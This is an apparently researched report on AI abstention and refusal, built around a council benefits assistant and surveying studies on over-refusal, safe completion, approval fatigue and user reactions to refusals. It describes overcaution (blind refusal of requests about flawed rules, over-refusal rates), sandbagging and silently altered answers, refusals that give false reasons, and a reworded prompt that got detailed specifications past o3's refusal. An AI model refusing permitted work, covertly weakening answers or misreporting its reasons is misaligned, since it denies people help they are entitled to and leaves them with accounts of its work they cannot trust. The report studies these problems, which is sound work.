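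Telling a model which threshold to use worked less precisely. GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but it was too cautious. Even when it was 80 per cent confident, it abstained about half the time at a stated threshold of 46 per cent. Gemma seldom abstained under the same instructions until the researchers reworded them. A council that tells its assistant to answer only when it is 96 per cent sure would therefore need to test whether the assistant follows that instruction. It would need to run the test on the model it has bought, because Kumaran and colleagues used older models and multiple-choice questions.

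*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises results from two earlier benchmarks. In AbstentionBench, even leading models struggled to abstain on questions that had no answer. On a task in HalluLens, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 hallucinated less than the other models when it answered, but it also declined 56.77 per cent of the questions that had answers. Its low hallucination rate is weak evidence that it is useful, because a model can reduce its errors by answering fewer questions.

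Some 2026 models made the opposite mistake and answered when they should have abstained. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, looks at the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand and newer models have since appeared, but such large differences suggest that being generally good at answering questions does not make a model good at judging when to abstain.

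### Why harm needs a second rule

The threshold rule assumes that a correct answer is beneficial. But when the tenant asks the assistant to fill in the form as if her son lived elsewhere, skilled help does more harm, because a convincing false form is more likely to succeed than a clumsy one. The loss also falls on the council, which had no part in the request. The assistant therefore needs a second rule for deciding whether to help, based on the user's likely intent, the severity of the harm, and how much the answer adds to what the user could do alone.

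A simple version is to help when:

(1 − q) × B > q × a × H

Here q is the share of people making the request who intend harm, and B is the benefit to each of the others. H is the harm if a misuser succeeds, and a is how much the answer raises the chance of success.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites an example from OpenAI's guidance in which a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods so she can watch for them. Suppose 5 per cent of people who ask this are thieves, a successful theft does 100 times as much harm as the answer does good for an honest asker, and the answer raises a thief's chance of success by one percentage point because the methods are well known. If B, the benefit to an honest asker, is 1, the expected benefit is 0.95 and the expected harm is 0.05, so the system should answer.

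Suppose users ask a system for help making a biological weapon. Only one asker in 10,000 intends harm, but the answer raises that person's chance of success by ten percentage points, and success would do a million times as much harm as an honest asker gains. Measured in units of one honest asker's gain, the expected harm of answering a request is 10 and the expected benefit is just under 1, so the system should decline even though almost everyone who asks is honest.

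Nobody knows these quantities precisely, and asking about intent is of limited use because a thief can easily claim to own a shop, whereas the tenant has no reason to mislead the assistant about which documents she has. A system can sometimes avoid choosing between answering and declining by giving only the safe part of an answer. Pattison and colleagues note that developers have moved towards such graded responses for information that has both harmless and harmful uses.

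### Authority, consent, data quality and oversight

Codreanu's third principle is that a system should assess four things before it helps: authority, consent, data quality and whether there is oversight. The paper lists them in one sentence, without examples or a method for combining them, but the council's assistant provides an example of each.

*Authority* is whether the person may give the instruction. If a neighbour asks the assistant to change the bank account on the tenant's claim, it should refuse, however clear the request is. *Consent* is whether other people whose interests or information are involved have agreed. The tenant has authority over her own claim, but if she asks the assistant to look up her son's wages in the council's records, it should require his agreement first.

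*Data quality* is whether the system has the information it needs. If the rent on file is two years old, the assistant should ask for the current figure before estimating the claim. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which discusses when software can take over official reviews, makes the related point that a record the system is not permitted to read is effectively missing. A plausible answer does not supply the missing fact. *Oversight* is whether someone can catch a mistake in time. On a Saturday night, with no benefits officer on duty, the assistant could explain how to close a claim but should leave closing it until Monday.

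The four conditions affect the decision in different ways. Better data raises the chance of a right answer. Oversight reduces the loss from a wrong one, which lowers the threshold for answering. If a benefits officer catches 80 per cent of errors before they do harm, the expected loss from a wrong answer falls from £5,000 to £1,000, and the threshold from 96 to 83 per cent. Authority and consent are requirements, however confident the system is. An assistant that is 99 per cent sure it can change the bank details correctly still should not do it for the neighbour.

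This is a reason to enforce authority outside the model where possible. The council's payment system can reject any change the account holder has not confirmed, even if the assistant requests it. *The Last Human Gate* points out that an authorised result under such a system does not show that the model would have respected the limit on its own. To find out, the council would have to examine the requests its payment system rejected.

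### When models refuse too much

*Over-refusal* means declining requests that are harmless or answerable. Pattison and colleagues cite OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are safe. Across 32 models, safety scores and over-refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.89, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

Pattison and colleagues think this trade-off is probably structural. They also cite evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, and conclude that technical methods can reduce over-refusal. Both claims could be true if the trade-off comes from how developers currently train models.

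OR-Bench counts a refusal as a mistake only if the request was safe. Pattison and colleagues studied requests for help to break or get around rules. They define *blind refusal* as declining such a request without considering whether the rule deserves to be obeyed. They generated 1,290 cases, including control cases in which the rule was sound. In the others, the rule came from a body without proper authority, was unjust or absurd, was applied unfairly, or had a justified exception. A housing policy that discriminates against families is one example.

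The 18 model configurations gave usable help in 24.6 per cent of responses about flawed rules and 4.2 per cent of those about sound ones. They declined the other 75.4 per cent of requests about flawed rules, including 59.6 per cent of those that didn't call for knowledge that is dangerous in its own right. By the second rule, breaking a discriminatory housing policy may do little or no harm, so these models seem to treat the breach itself as the harm.

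The 75.4 per cent figure probably overstates how often the models responded badly. It includes replies that offered sympathy or directed the user to legal channels, and a tenant who risks eviction may be better off learning how to complain formally than how to evade her landlord's rules. The researchers had excluded users who asked for help with a complaint. The models also had only the user's word for the injustice. The researchers had removed cases where the injustice was debatable, but an assistant talking to a real tenant would not know what she had left out.

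The models often discussed why a rule might be illegitimate but still declined to help. An automated judge found such discussion in 57.5 per cent of the responses about flawed rules, though human reviewers thought the judge was too quick to find it. Refusing less often does not fix this. Grok-4 was far more permissive than the average model but only slightly better at telling flawed rules from sound ones. It helped in 58.0 per cent of cases with flawed rules and 33.5 per cent of cases with sound ones, a gap of 24.5 percentage points compared with an average of 20.3. Models in the GPT-5.4 family helped in at most 10.8 per cent of cases with flawed rules.

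### Asking for approval before acting

An AI agent takes actions, such as running commands or changing files, as well as producing text. Its mistakes may therefore do damage before anyone reads its output, which is why Codreanu wants a person to approve irreversible decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

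Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most commands are routine and deserve approval, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. But 62 per cent of users had at some point switched the checks off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which are instructions sent directly to the computer's operating system.

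An experiment provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's alternative, an automatic check that blocks risky actions, stopped 89 per cent of the same commands.

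Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default in its product. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. The automatic check also missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the testers' decline over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

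The earlier calculation considered each question in isolation and subtracted a fixed 0.1 points for it. If every request also makes the user less likely to notice the next dangerous one, the penalty should be larger, and a system should ask less often than that calculation suggests. It should save its requests for actions that are hard to undo and carry out routine ones without asking.

How much each request covers also seems to matter. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, but 3 per cent of its requests about single actions. Some of those rejections will be about taste or efficiency rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. If the council's assistant could submit claims, it would do better to show the tenant one summary of the finished form than to ask her to approve every box.

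The benefits officer, who has to review several hundred submissions a day, may likewise soon approve them all. *The Last Human Gate* observes that a review which approves every case isn't performing its function, however many transactions it processes. The council could guard against this by mixing in a few test claims with known errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many the officer catches.

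## What forms can a refusal take?

Once designers have decided when a system should decline, they still have to decide what the user gets instead. When the tenant asks the council's assistant to fill in her form as if her son still lived elsewhere, it could reply with one curt sentence, explain the problem, accuse her of fraud, or complete everything except the false entry. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify such replies in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* by how much of the task the system does, what reason it gives for not doing the rest, and how it words the reply.

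### One request, five replies

A system can do all of a task, part of it or none. These are five possible replies to the tenant:

| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Explained refusal | "I won't fill in the form that way, because it would give the council false information about who lives with you." |
| Redirection | "I won't leave your son off the form. If you tell me what he earns, I can work out how his return changes your claim." |
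| Partial compliance | "I've filled in your rent, income and savings. I've left the section on who lives with you blank." |
| Full compliance | "I've filled in the form and listed you as the only adult in the household." |

Li and colleagues classify a reply by what it delivers, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or promise an answer and then don't give one. By this test, the first three replies all count as non-compliance. A reply that went straight to explaining how to report the son's return would also count, because the tenant asked for a completed form. The partial reply gives the council little protection, since the tenant can write the one false line herself. Partial compliance works better when the user cannot easily supply the missing part.

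A refusal can be bare, giving no reason, or it can cite incapacity, policy or ethics. The assistant could say that it has no access to the form, that the council does not let it enter details it knows are false, or that leaving her son off would be dishonest. The first reason places responsibility on the limits of the software, the second on the council's rules, and the third on the tenant's request.

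A stated reason can also be false. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that the long-outdated Claude 3 Sonnet often said it couldn't draw pictures with text characters when it could. If the assistant falsely told the tenant that it had no access to the form, she might report a fault or try again the next day.

A refusal can be explicit ("I won't") or implied. It can also include an apology, sympathy, a moral judgement or an alternative. Linguists treat these additions as ways of managing *face*, the self-image a person wants others to accept. Any refusal threatens the user's face a little. An apology protects the user's face but somewhat harms the speaker's, while a moral judgement such as "that would be dishonest" does the reverse.

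### How current models refuse

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts, covering 14 kinds of harm, to 16 models and collected 3,200 responses. Most of the prompts came from an existing safety test and the rest from real conversations with chatbots. Two of the researchers classified 100 responses by hand, and GPT-5.5 then classified the full set. It agreed with the human labels on 95 per cent of judgements about how much the model did, 94 per cent of those about the model's reason, and 83 per cent of those about whether the reply carried out an alternative.

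The models complied fully with 17 per cent of the requests and partially with 4 per cent. A safety filter blocked another 2 per cent. For the remaining 77 per cent, the models replied but did not do what the user asked. That share ranged from 95 per cent for violent crime to 47 per cent for specialised advice.

| Feature | Share of non-compliant messages |
|---|---|
| Ethical reason | 70% |
| No reason | 23% |
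| Policy as the reason | 6% |
| Incapacity as the reason | 1% |
| Explicit refusal | 90% |
| Offer of an alternative or another topic | 55% |
| Alternative carried out in the same reply | 39% |

Most of the refusal messages that gave no reason came from GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, all older models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92 per cent of its refusals. These figures cover only stated reasons, which may not be what caused the models to refuse. For example, a model trained to follow its provider's policy may still justify a refusal on moral grounds.

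Apologies have almost disappeared from refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models. Models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, and those released by early 2026 in 0 to 4 per cent. Li and colleagues found no sustained increase in other friendly gestures in their place. They could not tell whether the companies wanted firmer refusals or whether the change was a side effect of training for something else.

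The models adapted their tone to the subject, though not always well. Replies about suicide and self-harm contained the most sympathy and the least judgement, but about 40 per cent of the refusals still presented the request or the intention behind it as wrong. Clinical guidance in Britain recommends a non-judgemental attitude towards people who self-harm, many of whom already feel ashamed. A sympathetic reply can also imply a judgement. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional if the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues see this as treating the user as ill, which might provoke an argument, but the suggestion might be right for someone who does have such thoughts.

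The study measured what models wrote, not how people reacted, so it cannot show that a judgemental refusal shames anyone or that an apology would help. All the prompts were harmful, so the results may not apply to a council assistant that mostly declines for lack of information, and they don't show how models word refusals of harmless requests. Li and colleagues classified reasons and wording only for complete non-compliance, which leaves out the partial answers that developers increasingly train models to give.

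### Judging the answer as well as the request

For years, developers trained models to answer safe requests in full and refuse unsafe ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, asked the company's o3 model how to remotely ignite a material used in fireworks, requesting the same information in two slightly different wordings. o3 gave detailed specifications when the question read like an engineering problem, but replied "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" when it sounded more like a plan.

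OpenAI's alternative, *safe completion*, trains a model to be as helpful as it can within the limits of a safety policy. In the first stage of training, the model learns to choose between three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and an alternative. In the second stage, it produces answers and receives a reward for each:

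reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer can score well on helpfulness directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering something useful. The table applies the formula to four possible answers, with invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
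| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Useful answer with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Training that rewards a model only for refusing correctly does not favor the third answer over the second. Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores does, and it also ensures that an answer with a safety score of 0 gets a total of 0, however helpful it is. But this method scores the borderline answer above the bare refusal, so a model that cannot produce a good alternative may learn to breach the policy mildly instead of refusing.

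Under OpenAI's revised policy, a model should consider whether its answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so it may describe car thieves' methods in general terms. But the request still matters. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else.

GPT-5 was the first model OpenAI trained this way. When asked the engineering version of the fireworks question, it withheld the figures but named the relevant safety standards and offered a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers.

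Yuan and colleagues ran two comparisons on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In the first, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on *dual-use* requests, whose answers could be used harmlessly or harmfully, and by 10 points on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the second comparison is more informative. It used two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained with safe completion gave safer answers to dual-use requests and was about as safe on the other requests. Its safe answers to malicious requests were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale.

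Part of that last gain comes from the scale. A bare refusal scores 1 by definition and a refusal with some safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point by adding advice that the user ignores. Human reviewers, who provide a better check, saw pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without knowing which model had written them or what OpenAI's policy was. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion answers as safe, against 87 per cent for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53 per cent of pairs and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30 per cent.

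Safety also declined slightly on malicious requests about illegal acts. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor, as one would expect if the reward tolerates borderline answers. They scored each reply separately, so the tests do not measure how much a patient user could assemble from several individually harmless replies. OpenAI ran all the tests on its own models, although the reviewers came from outside the company.

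The idea has since spread. In September 2025, OpenAI adopted safe completion as the refusal style in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave (*Model Release Notes*). *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a variant that keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive help, whereas some earlier methods replace the refusal with safe content. With this variant, the tenant would read "I won't leave your son off the form, but here is how to report his return" rather than a page about reporting changes that never mentions her request.

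### Refusals the user may not notice

The tenant might at least become suspicious if she gets a page that never mentions her request. Other forms of refusal are harder to detect. A filter can block the reply, the provider can pass the conversation to another model, or the system can answer a different question without saying so or give a worse answer than it could have.

*Blocked replies.* For the 2 per cent of requests that a filter stopped, Li and colleagues received an error from the service instead of a message from the model. They call this "in some ways a maximally bare refusal". A researcher can look up an error code, but the tenant would probably think the website was broken. She might send the question repeatedly, or give up on a legitimate claim.

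*Switched models.* In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT had been sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a different type of model from the one in use. It would now send many of them to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which OpenAI considered just as good for this purpose and faster. The switch may well give the user a better answer, but OpenAI said only that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked", and someone in acute distress is unlikely to ask.

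Providers also switch models for reasons unrelated to safety. Since March 2026, paying ChatGPT users who reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking have received answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, according to the same release notes. A user who doesn't notice the change may trust the smaller model as much as the larger one, and this poor calibration would have little to do with her own judgement.

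Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model offered as two products. Fable is generally available and has additional safety measures for dual-use capabilities. Mythos lacks those measures and is available only to approved organisations. A chemist who reads this knows that Fable may withhold help that the underlying model could give, but not whether it has done so in a particular answer.

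*Reinterpreted requests.* The assistant could fill in the tenant's form listing her son at her address and say only "Here is your form." She might sign and send it without noticing the change. Li and colleagues mention silent reinterpretation as one form of non-compliance. It seems fairly rare in response to openly harmful prompts, because it would fall within the 10 per cent of refusals that were implicit, and some of those did express reluctance.

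*Weakened answers.* A system that deliberately performs below its ability is *sandbagging*. If the tenant asked for a letter contesting the council's decision, the assistant could write a weak one and present it as its best work. This is the hardest form to detect, because the user receives the letter she asked for. A classification like Li and colleagues', which is based on whether a reply does the requested task, could count the letter as full compliance.

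A system's answers reveal little about how much effort went into them. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at its lower settings and accidentally reduced it at the "Extended" setting too. People who had chosen longer thinking received less of it than before until OpenAI restored the Extended setting on 4 February. The company disclosed the mistake in its release notes. This was not a refusal, but a provider could deliberately reduce effort on particular topics in the same way, and users would see just as little sign of it in the answers.

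### What providers require their models to disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should decline requests. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its general-access Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. The company wants to avoid "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help. Under a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, if Claude helps with all or part of a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. Claude may keep its reasons for declining private if that seems prudent, but it must be open that it isn't helping. The constitution's term for this is a "transparent conscientious objector".

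These rules would prohibit the weak letter and the silently altered form. They would allow an AI to say "I won't fill in that section" without explaining why. Mowshowitz thinks being open about holding back is a good rule for people too.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) requires a model that cannot fulfil an instruction to say so explicitly and then try to follow the remaining instructions. In one example, a user asks for a flatmate advertisement that excludes white people. In the recommended reply, the model says that it can't include a racial exclusion and provides the rest of the advertisement.

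The Spec requires the model to refuse requests for help with illegal acts, but makes explaining the refusal optional. The model may add neutral facts about the law and the likely consequences, or suggest alternatives, without judging or shaming the user. It must never ask about the user's intentions to decide whether to refuse. For example, it should decline to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who says he wants to buy enough explosives for it, but should do the calculation if he only asks for the volume, since mentioning a bomb is no evidence of a plan.

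Both companies, then, expect a model to make clear that it is not doing something, and both allow it to leave out the reason in at least some cases. The Spec is less clear about conflicting instructions. Models should typically ignore any instruction that conflicts with one from a higher authority, such as a rule set by the deployer. The same passage requires them to be explicit about instructions they cannot fulfil, but it is unclear whether this includes the ones they ignore. Suppose the council had told its assistant never to estimate payments. On one reading, the assistant could skip the tenant's request for an estimate and answer the rest of her message. On the other, it would have to tell her that it had left something out. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in the August 2026 update.

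Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always follow these rules. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's refusals became more judgemental between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3, although the Spec discourages judging the user. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because their category of negative judgement includes calling an act illegal or harmful, and the Spec allows a model to state such facts neutrally.

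A larger gap concerns measures outside the model. OpenAI notes that it may also block requests or monitor for unusual activity, but that the Spec does not cover these measures. Requiring the model to be open about declining therefore does little to help a user whose message never reached it. The provider or deployer would need a separate rule for its filters and model switches. For instance, the council could show a notice with a link to the benefits office whenever a filter blocks a reply.

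### How much should a refusal explain?

When an assistant tells the user that it has refused, the user can decide what to do next. If it tells the tenant that it hasn't completed the form, she loses a few minutes but can correct a misunderstanding, complete the form herself or phone the council. If it hides the refusal, she can't appeal against it, and she may rely on a form that differs from the one she asked for and lose weeks of benefit.

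When an answer is too dangerous to give, an open refusal withholds it as well as a covertly weakened answer does, without deceiving anyone. One argument for concealment is that a weakened answer could waste a criminal's time, while an open refusal sends him elsewhere. But the system cannot reliably tell who the criminals are. In the biological weapons example, one asker in 10,000 intended harm, so a false answer would deceive 9,999 honest people to mislead one, and some of those honest people might act on it in a laboratory.

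Giving detailed reasons is harder to justify, because the details can help people get around the rule. Someone who learns that a particular phrase caused the refusal can remove the phrase and try again. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even their general account of how models refuse could help people with bad intentions, though they did not measure this risk.

The o3 example suggests that withholding the reason for a refusal offers only limited protection. The model didn't explain its refusal, yet a small change of wording, which anyone could have found by trial and error, was enough to get the full specifications. Safe completion makes rewording less useful because a dangerous detail remains dangerous however the request is worded. A model can therefore say that it won't provide quantities for explosives without revealing a way round the rule.

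Reasons based on intent reveal more about how to avoid a refusal. If a model explains that it refused the bomb calculation because the user said he was building a bomb, he knows to leave out his purpose next time.

The council could explain its rules in general terms and keep the details of its security checks private. Telling the tenant that a form must list everyone who lives with her does not help a fraudster. But if her neighbour tries to change the bank account on her claim and gets one of three security questions wrong, the assistant should tell him only that it could not confirm his identity. If it told him which answer was wrong, he would know that the other two were right and that he had to change only that one.

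## How do refusals affect users' trust?

The tenant may be annoyed when the assistant refuses to leave her son off the form. She might decide it is useless and stop using it, or she might conclude that a system that won't help her mislead the council is unlikely to mislead her. Codreanu hypothesizes that appropriate refusals of harmful requests lead to better calibrated trust, which is closer to the second reaction.

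Most researchers have measured how people rate a refusal just after reading it, which is easier than measuring its effect on trust. People rate refusals badly, though they rate some kinds much better than others.

### Which refusals do people mind least?

Wester and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared a brief denial that gave no reason with three other styles of refusal, which they call factual, diverting and opinionated. One study covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and the other covered requests its policies ruled out. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally liked the diverting style.

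Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, also varied the user's motive. Their 480 American participants each judged eight replies. Participants saw a neutral question and imagined having a given motive for asking it. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a light-hearted book, or might want material to use against particular groups. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. Four complied fully, and the others were a direct refusal, an explained refusal, a redirection and a partial answer. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration.

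The imagined motive had almost no effect on the ratings overall, but the form of the reply had a large effect. Participants liked full compliance best, even when playing someone with a harmful purpose. Direct refusals lowered the ratings most. Partial compliance lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, by less than half as much. Explained refusals and redirections fell in between, with explained refusals rated slightly higher, especially on transparency. However, participants playing someone with a harmful purpose reacted worse to a refusal than those playing someone with a harmless purpose.

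How well the reply matched the participant's expectations was the best predictor of every rating. This suggests that a system could soften its refusals by telling people beforehand what it won't do. But participants judged the match at the same time as everything else, so their overall impression of the reply may explain part of the link.

Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance, the refusal that people minded least, more narrowly than most developers would. They mean a reply that looks cooperative but is deliberately vague, without disclosing that anything is being withheld. They write that it creates "an illusion of compliance". Participants might therefore not have recognised it as a refusal, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on openness would probably forbid it. Participants also had no use for the answers, so they never found out what was missing. The tenant could be happy with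 a vague page about changes in a household until a benefits officer asked her for the figure it had left out. A partial answer that makes clear what it leaves out might be rated as highly, but the study did not include one.

### Votes against refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used votes from people who had asked their own questions, unlike experiments in which participants react to somebody else's. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two models and then vote for the better reply or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them, which was right 88 per cent of the time on replies held back for testing. He then applied it to 49,938 comparisons in which the visitor had asked a single question.

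Pasch separates ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or propriety, from technical ones. Technical refusals include both cases where the model lacks information and cases where it cannot do the task, such as looking up today's gold price. He also counts replies that attempt the task but add a caveat.

| Reply | Comparisons won | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
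| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

After controlling for differences such as model quality and reply length, Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers a reply's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. One possible reason for the gap is that "that would be inappropriate" is a judgement of the person who asked, while "I can't look that up" describes the software.

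Voters were less harsh on refusals when the request was clearly harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects harmful content, flagged 30 per cent of the prompts that had led to ethical refusals. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11 per cent of their comparisons and lost 43 per cent, while refusals of the rest won 7 per cent and lost 55 per cent. The unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, so many of the votes against refusing them may have been complaints about over-refusal. Results varied by type of harm, though, with refusals winning 15 per cent of the time on prompts flagged for illegal activity but only 5 per cent on those flagged for violence.

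Longer ethical refusals also did better. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a 9-point higher win rate, and Pasch suggests that users appreciate the reasons and alternatives that longer refusals tend to contain. However, the same increase was associated with a gain of about 8 points across all types of reply, so voters may just like long replies. Refusals that stayed closer to the wording of the question also did slightly better, by 1.6 points for ethical refusals and 2.5 for technical ones.

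Arena voters compare two replies, which makes refusals look worse than they might in ordinary use. An Arena visitor often sees a full answer next to the refusal, whereas the tenant sees only the council assistant's reply. Arena visitors are also self-selected, and their votes predate the refusal style that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. Finally, a vote records which reply someone preferred at that moment, and the voter may never have found out whether the winning answer was true.

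### A wrong answer or no answer?

Nahar and colleagues compared people's reactions to true answers, hallucinations and abstentions (which they call refusals). In February 2026 they recruited 599 people in the United States. Each person read 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with a reply to each. The researchers had used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to prepare a true and a hallucinated answer to each question, and checked both.

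One group saw nine true answers and nine hallucinations. Two groups saw eight of each and two abstentions, and another two saw seven of each and four abstentions. In each pair, one group read only that the system was unable to answer. The other also read a reason, either that the system had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5 and the accuracy of each answer on a similar scale.

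Every group that saw abstentions was most satisfied with true answers, but more satisfied with hallucinations than with abstentions. Participants did notice a difference in quality, rating true answers 0.82 points more accurate than hallucinations on average.

These results don't show that people knowingly choose falsehoods. The average accuracy rating was 3.50, and every group saw as many true answers as false ones, so hallucinations must have scored about 3.1, just above the middle of the scale. The typical participant thought a hallucination might well be right and faced no consequences if it was wrong. Someone with more to lose, such as a tenant with £5,000 at stake, might prefer the abstention.

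Giving a reason helped only when abstentions were rare. The table shows average satisfaction with the abstentions themselves.

| Abstentions among the 18 replies | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Only the increase in the first row is large and statistically significant. The experiment doesn't show why. The system had only two reasons to offer, so people who saw four abstentions read each reason twice, and the repetition may have made them sound like excuses. Users might tire less quickly of an assistant that said exactly what was missing ("the council's rules don't mention irregular shifts"). Even with rare, explained abstentions, average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.21, slightly below the 3.38 in the group that never saw an abstention.

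At the end, participants rated the system as a whole on 13 items, including competence, trustworthiness, friendliness and whether they intended to use it in future. The five groups' ratings did not differ. Participants seem to have disliked the abstentions without thinking less of the system.

One exception was people with a strong *need for cognitive closure*, a dislike of uncertainty that psychologists measure with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". Those one standard deviation above the average rated the system that always answered 0.41 points higher than the systems that sometimes abstained. They were also worse at telling true answers from hallucinations. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than hallucinations, compared with 0.93 points for people one standard deviation below the average. Users who prefer a system that always answers would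 therefore also be more easily misled by it.

### What happens when developers train on preferences?

These ratings matter beyond the experiment because developers use similar ones to train models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare or rate replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements. The LLM then learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

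The figures from Nahar and colleagues give a rough idea of what a model would learn from satisfaction alone. In the group that saw no abstentions, average satisfaction was 3.38. True answers scored about 0.75 points more than hallucinations, which puts them at roughly 3.75 and 3.0. If a system's chance of being right is p, the satisfaction it can expect from answering is:

3.0 + 0.75 × p

Even when p is 0, this comes to 3.0, which is above the highest rating for abstentions, 1.91. A model trained only on these ratings would never abstain, however sure it was that its answer was wrong. The ratings therefore encourage guessing more than accuracy tests do, since those tests give zero to both an abstention and a guess that has no chance of being right.

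The problem is more obvious for harmful requests, because Zheng and colleagues found that people with a harmful purpose also preferred full compliance. However, reward models' rankings do not always match users' preferences. The researchers tested five reward models, along with GPT-4o as a judge. When an innocent-looking question came with a harmful motive, most of the reward models switched from favoring full or partial compliance to favoring direct and explained refusals. They were less consistent on questions that looked harmful from the start. Two ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower.

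The reward models often gave partial compliance the lowest score of any type of refusal, and the nine language models in the study rarely used it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that training pushes models away from the refusals users like. That may be true, but it is not clearly a fault when the reply is deliberately vague, since it is reasonable to give a low score to an answer that is neither much help nor an honest refusal. The models in the study are also older than GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to give the safe part of an answer.

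A developer who wants a model to abstain when it should has to reward something other than users' immediate reactions. Nahar and colleagues recommend separately measuring whether answers are correct, whether refusals are appropriate, and how users perceive both. Raters who know the right answer could penalize errors, as in the threshold rule. If tenants keep giving a thumbs-down when the council's assistant abstains on questions about irregular shifts, those ratings are a poor reason to make it guess, but the council may want to have it offer a call from a benefits officer.

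### Refusals in mental-health support

Participants in these experiments had no prior experience with the system that refused them. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals among people who already used LLMs for mental-health support. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 of these users and 21 professionals, including therapists and psychiatrists, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

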